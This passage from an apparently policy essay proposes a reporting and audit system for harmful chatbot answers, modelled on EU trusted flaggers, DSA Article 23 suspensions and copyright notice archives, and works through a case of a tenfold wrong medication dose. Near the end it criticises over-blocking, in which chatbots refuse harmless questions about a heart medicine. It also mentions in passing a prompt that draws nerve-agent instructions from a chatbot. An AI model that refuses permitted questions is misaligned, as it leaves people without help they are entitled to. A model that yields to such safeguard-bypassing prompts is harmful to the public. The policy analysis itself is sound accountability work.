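Dispute bodies correct decisions after the company makes them, while trusted flaggers are meant to help earlier by giving reviewers reliable notices to read first. Under Article 22 of the Digital Services Act, a national regulator can grant this status to an organisation that has expertise in some kind of illegal content, is independent of the platforms and reports carefully. Online platforms must give its notices priority and decide on them without undue delay, as Radel-Cormann (2026) explains in *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines*. They must still check whether the content is illegal.

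There were more than 70 trusted flaggers by mid-2026, including the Bank of Ireland, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission seeks contributions on draft guidelines on trusted flaggers under DSA*. France's first was e-Enfance, a child-protection association that runs a national helpline and describes its work in its *Transparency Report 2025* (2026).

Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin (2026), in *There is literally zero funding*, interviewed eight people from seven of these organisations and held a workshop with some of them. They conclude from the flaggers' own accounts that the status makes platforms act faster and more often, but nobody has measured the difference. Workshop participants could not agree whether to measure response time from when they sent a notice or from when the platform acknowledged it, and some acknowledgements never came.

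Some flaggers found reporting easier before. One used to email Meta a single long list of web addresses and now has to submit them 20 at a time. Another platform accepts only ten at a time, through a link that expires after an hour. One interviewee said the procedures seemed "designed to make your work miserable".

Flaggers get no extra funding for the work. One organisation spent more than 200 hours on its application, and an interviewee knew of others that had not applied because nobody would pay them. Flaggers also get poor feedback. One had sent dozens of reports and thought that fewer than ten appeared in the EU's public database of moderation decisions. Another reported material as illegal, and platforms replied that it did not violate their terms of service, without addressing whether it was illegal.

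Trusted status doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Urban and colleagues found questionable claims in 28.4 percent of the copyright requests they studied, most of which came from senders Google had vetted. One enforcement company could even delete files itself at 18 file-hosting services. Urban's team recommends that services check samples of trusted senders' notices and drop senders with high rejection rates. In Europe, only the regulator can withdraw trusted status, and the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 cover how it should do so.

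For AI, a pharmacists' association would make a good trusted flagger. It could check a dose and try several wordings of the question before reporting. But Article 22 covers only illegal content on online platforms, so extending the system to wrong doses from a chatbot would require a new rule.

Giving some groups priority also leaves less review time for everyone else. If a company can review 100 reports a day and trusted flaggers send 80, only 20 of the public's reports can be reviewed. Sekwenz and colleagues expect that some causes will never get a flagger, because the start-up costs are high and nobody reimburses them. A law could reserve part of the reviewers' time for ordinary reports. It could also have the regulator collect a levy from AI companies to fund flaggers, since a flagger that took money directly from a company would lose its independence.

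### Suspending careless senders

Article 23 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to warn people who frequently send manifestly unfounded notices, and then to stop processing their notices for a reasonable period. The same applies to people who frequently make unfounded complaints about a platform's decisions. Unlike the damages rule in section 512(f), this rule doesn't require a victim to sue.

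The rule was written to restrain both groups, but platforms have used it almost entirely against the second, people who object to a decision. *DSA appeals*, a compilation of the platforms' own reports, counts 438 suspensions for unfounded notices in the second half of 2025 and 1,654,304 for unfounded complaints. YouTube imposed about 92 percent of the complaint suspensions, but the other platforms still suspended some 137,000 people or accounts for unfounded complaints. The platforms define complaints differently, and baseless complaints may be more common than baseless notices. KPMG also found that, of the duties under the Act, content moderation drew the most negative opinions from outside auditors, and it singled out the articles on complaints, trusted flaggers and misuse.

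AI companies could easily punish people whose reports are true. In the earlier example, 100 retries failed to reproduce a rare fault for about nine in ten true reports. A company that treated those reports as unfounded would suspend some of its best reporters.

The company should never count a failed attempt to reproduce a fault towards suspending the sender who reported it. It should count fabricated evidence and a long series of reports that contain nothing anyone could check. In less serious cases, it could keep accepting the sender's reports but move them down the queue.

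Copyright services also give extra scrutiny to notices from first-time senders, competitors of the target and people who write badly, according to Urban and colleagues. The check on competitors would suit AI reports. The other two would mostly delay reports from ordinary people, who may report only one dangerous answer in their lives and may not be writing in their first language.

### Forms and archives

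Services adopted web forms to fix incomplete notices, and the forms worked. Before that, staff spent a disproportionate amount of time chasing missing details. One community site found that a form, combined with an explanation of copyright, significantly reduced the number of users' quarrels that became formal complaints.

There is much less evidence that forms make the claims themselves more accurate. An early study of notices sent between 2002 and 2005, which Fiala and Husovec cite, found significant problems in 31 percent. In the 2013 web search sample, in which every request came through Google's form, the figure was 28.4 percent. The senders and methods had changed, so the comparison is rough, but it shows no large improvement. Erickson and Kretschmer, however, think accuracy rose after Google gave trusted senders structured forms.

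An AI company can fill in much of the form itself, including the model's version and the conversation. The most useful question to ask the user is how she knows the answer is wrong. A user who checked a dose against the medicine's leaflet, for example, can name the leaflet. Someone who writes "it just seems high" should still be able to send the report, and the reviewer will know nobody has checked the dose yet.

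Public archives help expose abuse that no single recipient can see. Google began sending notices to Lumen in 2002, after the Church of Scientology had used copyright claims against pages that criticised it. Researchers later used Lumen to discover the back-dated copies and the campaign of stock phrases described earlier. Those discoveries usually came after the removals, so the archive is better at exposing abuse than at preventing it. It also covers few companies. Many hosts didn't want to publish unproven accusations against their own users.

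Urban and colleagues propose a central archive that would receive a copy of every notice when the sender submits it to the service. The same click would send both. The public version would hide the names of the people accused and, at least for a time, of individuals who send notices on their own behalf, but researchers could apply to see more.

AI reports would need stricter treatment, to protect medical details as well as names. Publishing the tenfold dose, clearly marked as wrong, would warn other patients. But a prompt that makes a chatbot explain how to produce a nerve agent might still work on other companies' models after the first company has fixed its own. For such reports, the public archive should give only the subject, date and outcome.

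### The wrong dose from start to finish

Suppose a law combined the better parts of these remedies into one procedure for chatbots. The numbers and deadlines below are illustrative.

The woman presses a button under the wrong answer and a form opens. She can see what it will send and delete her father's name. She fills in what is wrong, how she knows, and whether anyone has suffered harm, a question that is also on FLARE-AI's form. She doesn't have to pay a deposit or swear an oath. Her father's doctor, who has no account, could report the answer through a web page and attach a screenshot.

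Software then groups her report with 11 others about the same medicine. It matches reports by drug and type of error, since the wording of each answer may differ. The reviewer sees how many separate conversations and accounts are involved, so a person who presses the button 500 times on one answer counts once. One credible report of a possibly fatal error is enough for urgent review. The size of the group doesn't determine its priority, so organisers of mass flagging have little to gain.

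The company finds the chatbot's answer in its log, and a pharmacist confirms that the dose is ten times too high. The report is therefore true even if the company can't reproduce the error. The company still needs to test how common the error is. It asks the question 3,000 times in several hundred wordings, using the relevant details from the original conversations, and gets three wrong answers. The true rate is probably between about one in 4,800 and one in 340. If a million people ask the question each year, that means between 200 and 2,900 of them will get a dangerous answer. Even 200 would justify a repair, so the company doesn't need a more precise estimate before it acts.

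How quickly it must act depends on the possible harm:

| Possible harm | A person reviews the report | Temporary measure | Tested repair, or written reasons for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or serious injury | 1 day | 3 days | 60 days |
| Serious loss, such as a false accusation of a crime | 7 days | 14 days | 90 days |
| Minor error | Random sample only | None | None |

The first deadline here requires only that somebody look at the report, whereas the 48-hour limit in the TAKE IT DOWN Act applies to the removal itself. The temporary measure can be narrow, such as an instruction to check this medicine's dose against the official range. Reviewers have 60 days for the harder decision about how to change the model, because under time pressure they will do no better than the students did with difficult mazes.

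All 12 people then receive the same reply. It states that the company confirmed the error and explains how many tests the company ran, how many failed, what it has done for now, when it expects to finish the repair and how to challenge the decision. If the company had tested the wrong tablet strength, the woman could point that out.

Complaints in Europe suggest that users want reasons for moderation decisions. According to heise online's *DSA Report*, Germany's coordinating regulator received 2,033 complaints about possible breaches of the Digital Services Act in 2025, mainly about inadequate justifications for account suspensions and a lack of transparency about removals. Virkkunen (2026), in *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen*, credits the Act's required explanations and appeals with the return of millions of pieces of content. The Commission is judging its own law, but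 the platforms' reversals of their own decisions support its claim.

Because the error could kill someone, the company also sends the file to a regulator as soon as it confirms the report, without waiting for the repair. The regulator can then ask other chatbot companies to run the same 3,000 questions. The regulator also needs to know how many reports each company rejected, since a company that confirms very few faults would otherwise look safe.

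### Checking decisions that nobody contests

Because so few people contest decisions, counting complaints can't reveal how often the company is wrong, but checking a random sample of decisions can. Urban and colleagues recommend that services have people review random samples when they receive too many notices to read them all.

A random audit can estimate how many valid reports an AI company rejects without relying on complaints. Suppose the company rejects 200,000 reports in a year and an independent auditor rechecks 400 of them at random. If eight were valid, about 2 percent of the rejections were wrong, and the company probably rejected between 1,700 and 7,800 valid reports that year.

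A simple random sample will usually miss rare, dangerous mistakes. If 20 of the 200,000 rejected reports described a potentially fatal dose, an auditor who sampled 400 at random would have about a 4 percent chance of seeing even one. If all 20 were among 5,000 rejected reports about medicines, and she sampled 400 of those instead, the chance would be about 81 percent. She should therefore take extra samples of reports on dangerous subjects. She should also check how the company classified each report, because the company can avoid the short deadlines by calling a serious error minor.

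The auditor would check blocks the same way, by drawing a sample of refused questions and asking a pharmacist how many were harmless. If 380 of 400 refused questions about the heart medicine came from people with ordinary reasons to ask, the company should narrow the block. This check would count the nurse's loss even though she never objected.

Sampling also offers a way to use Fiala and Husovec's fee when no one complains. The company would pay for each wrongly rejected report or excessive block the auditor finds. Because she checks only one rejected report in 500, the charge for a wrong rejection has to be 500 times larger to have the same effect. Charging $5,000 for each one she finds would give the company about as much reason to be careful as a $10 fee for every wrong rejection. But if the charge for one kind of error is much larger than for the other, the company will make more errors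 of the kind with the smaller charge.

An auditor who spent half an hour on each of 400 rejected reports and 400 refused questions would need 400 hours a year. OpenAI could easily afford that, but a company with five employees and a chatbot built on someone else's model could not. The regulator could audit small providers less often and make the model's developer run the 3,000 tests, since only the developer can repair the model.
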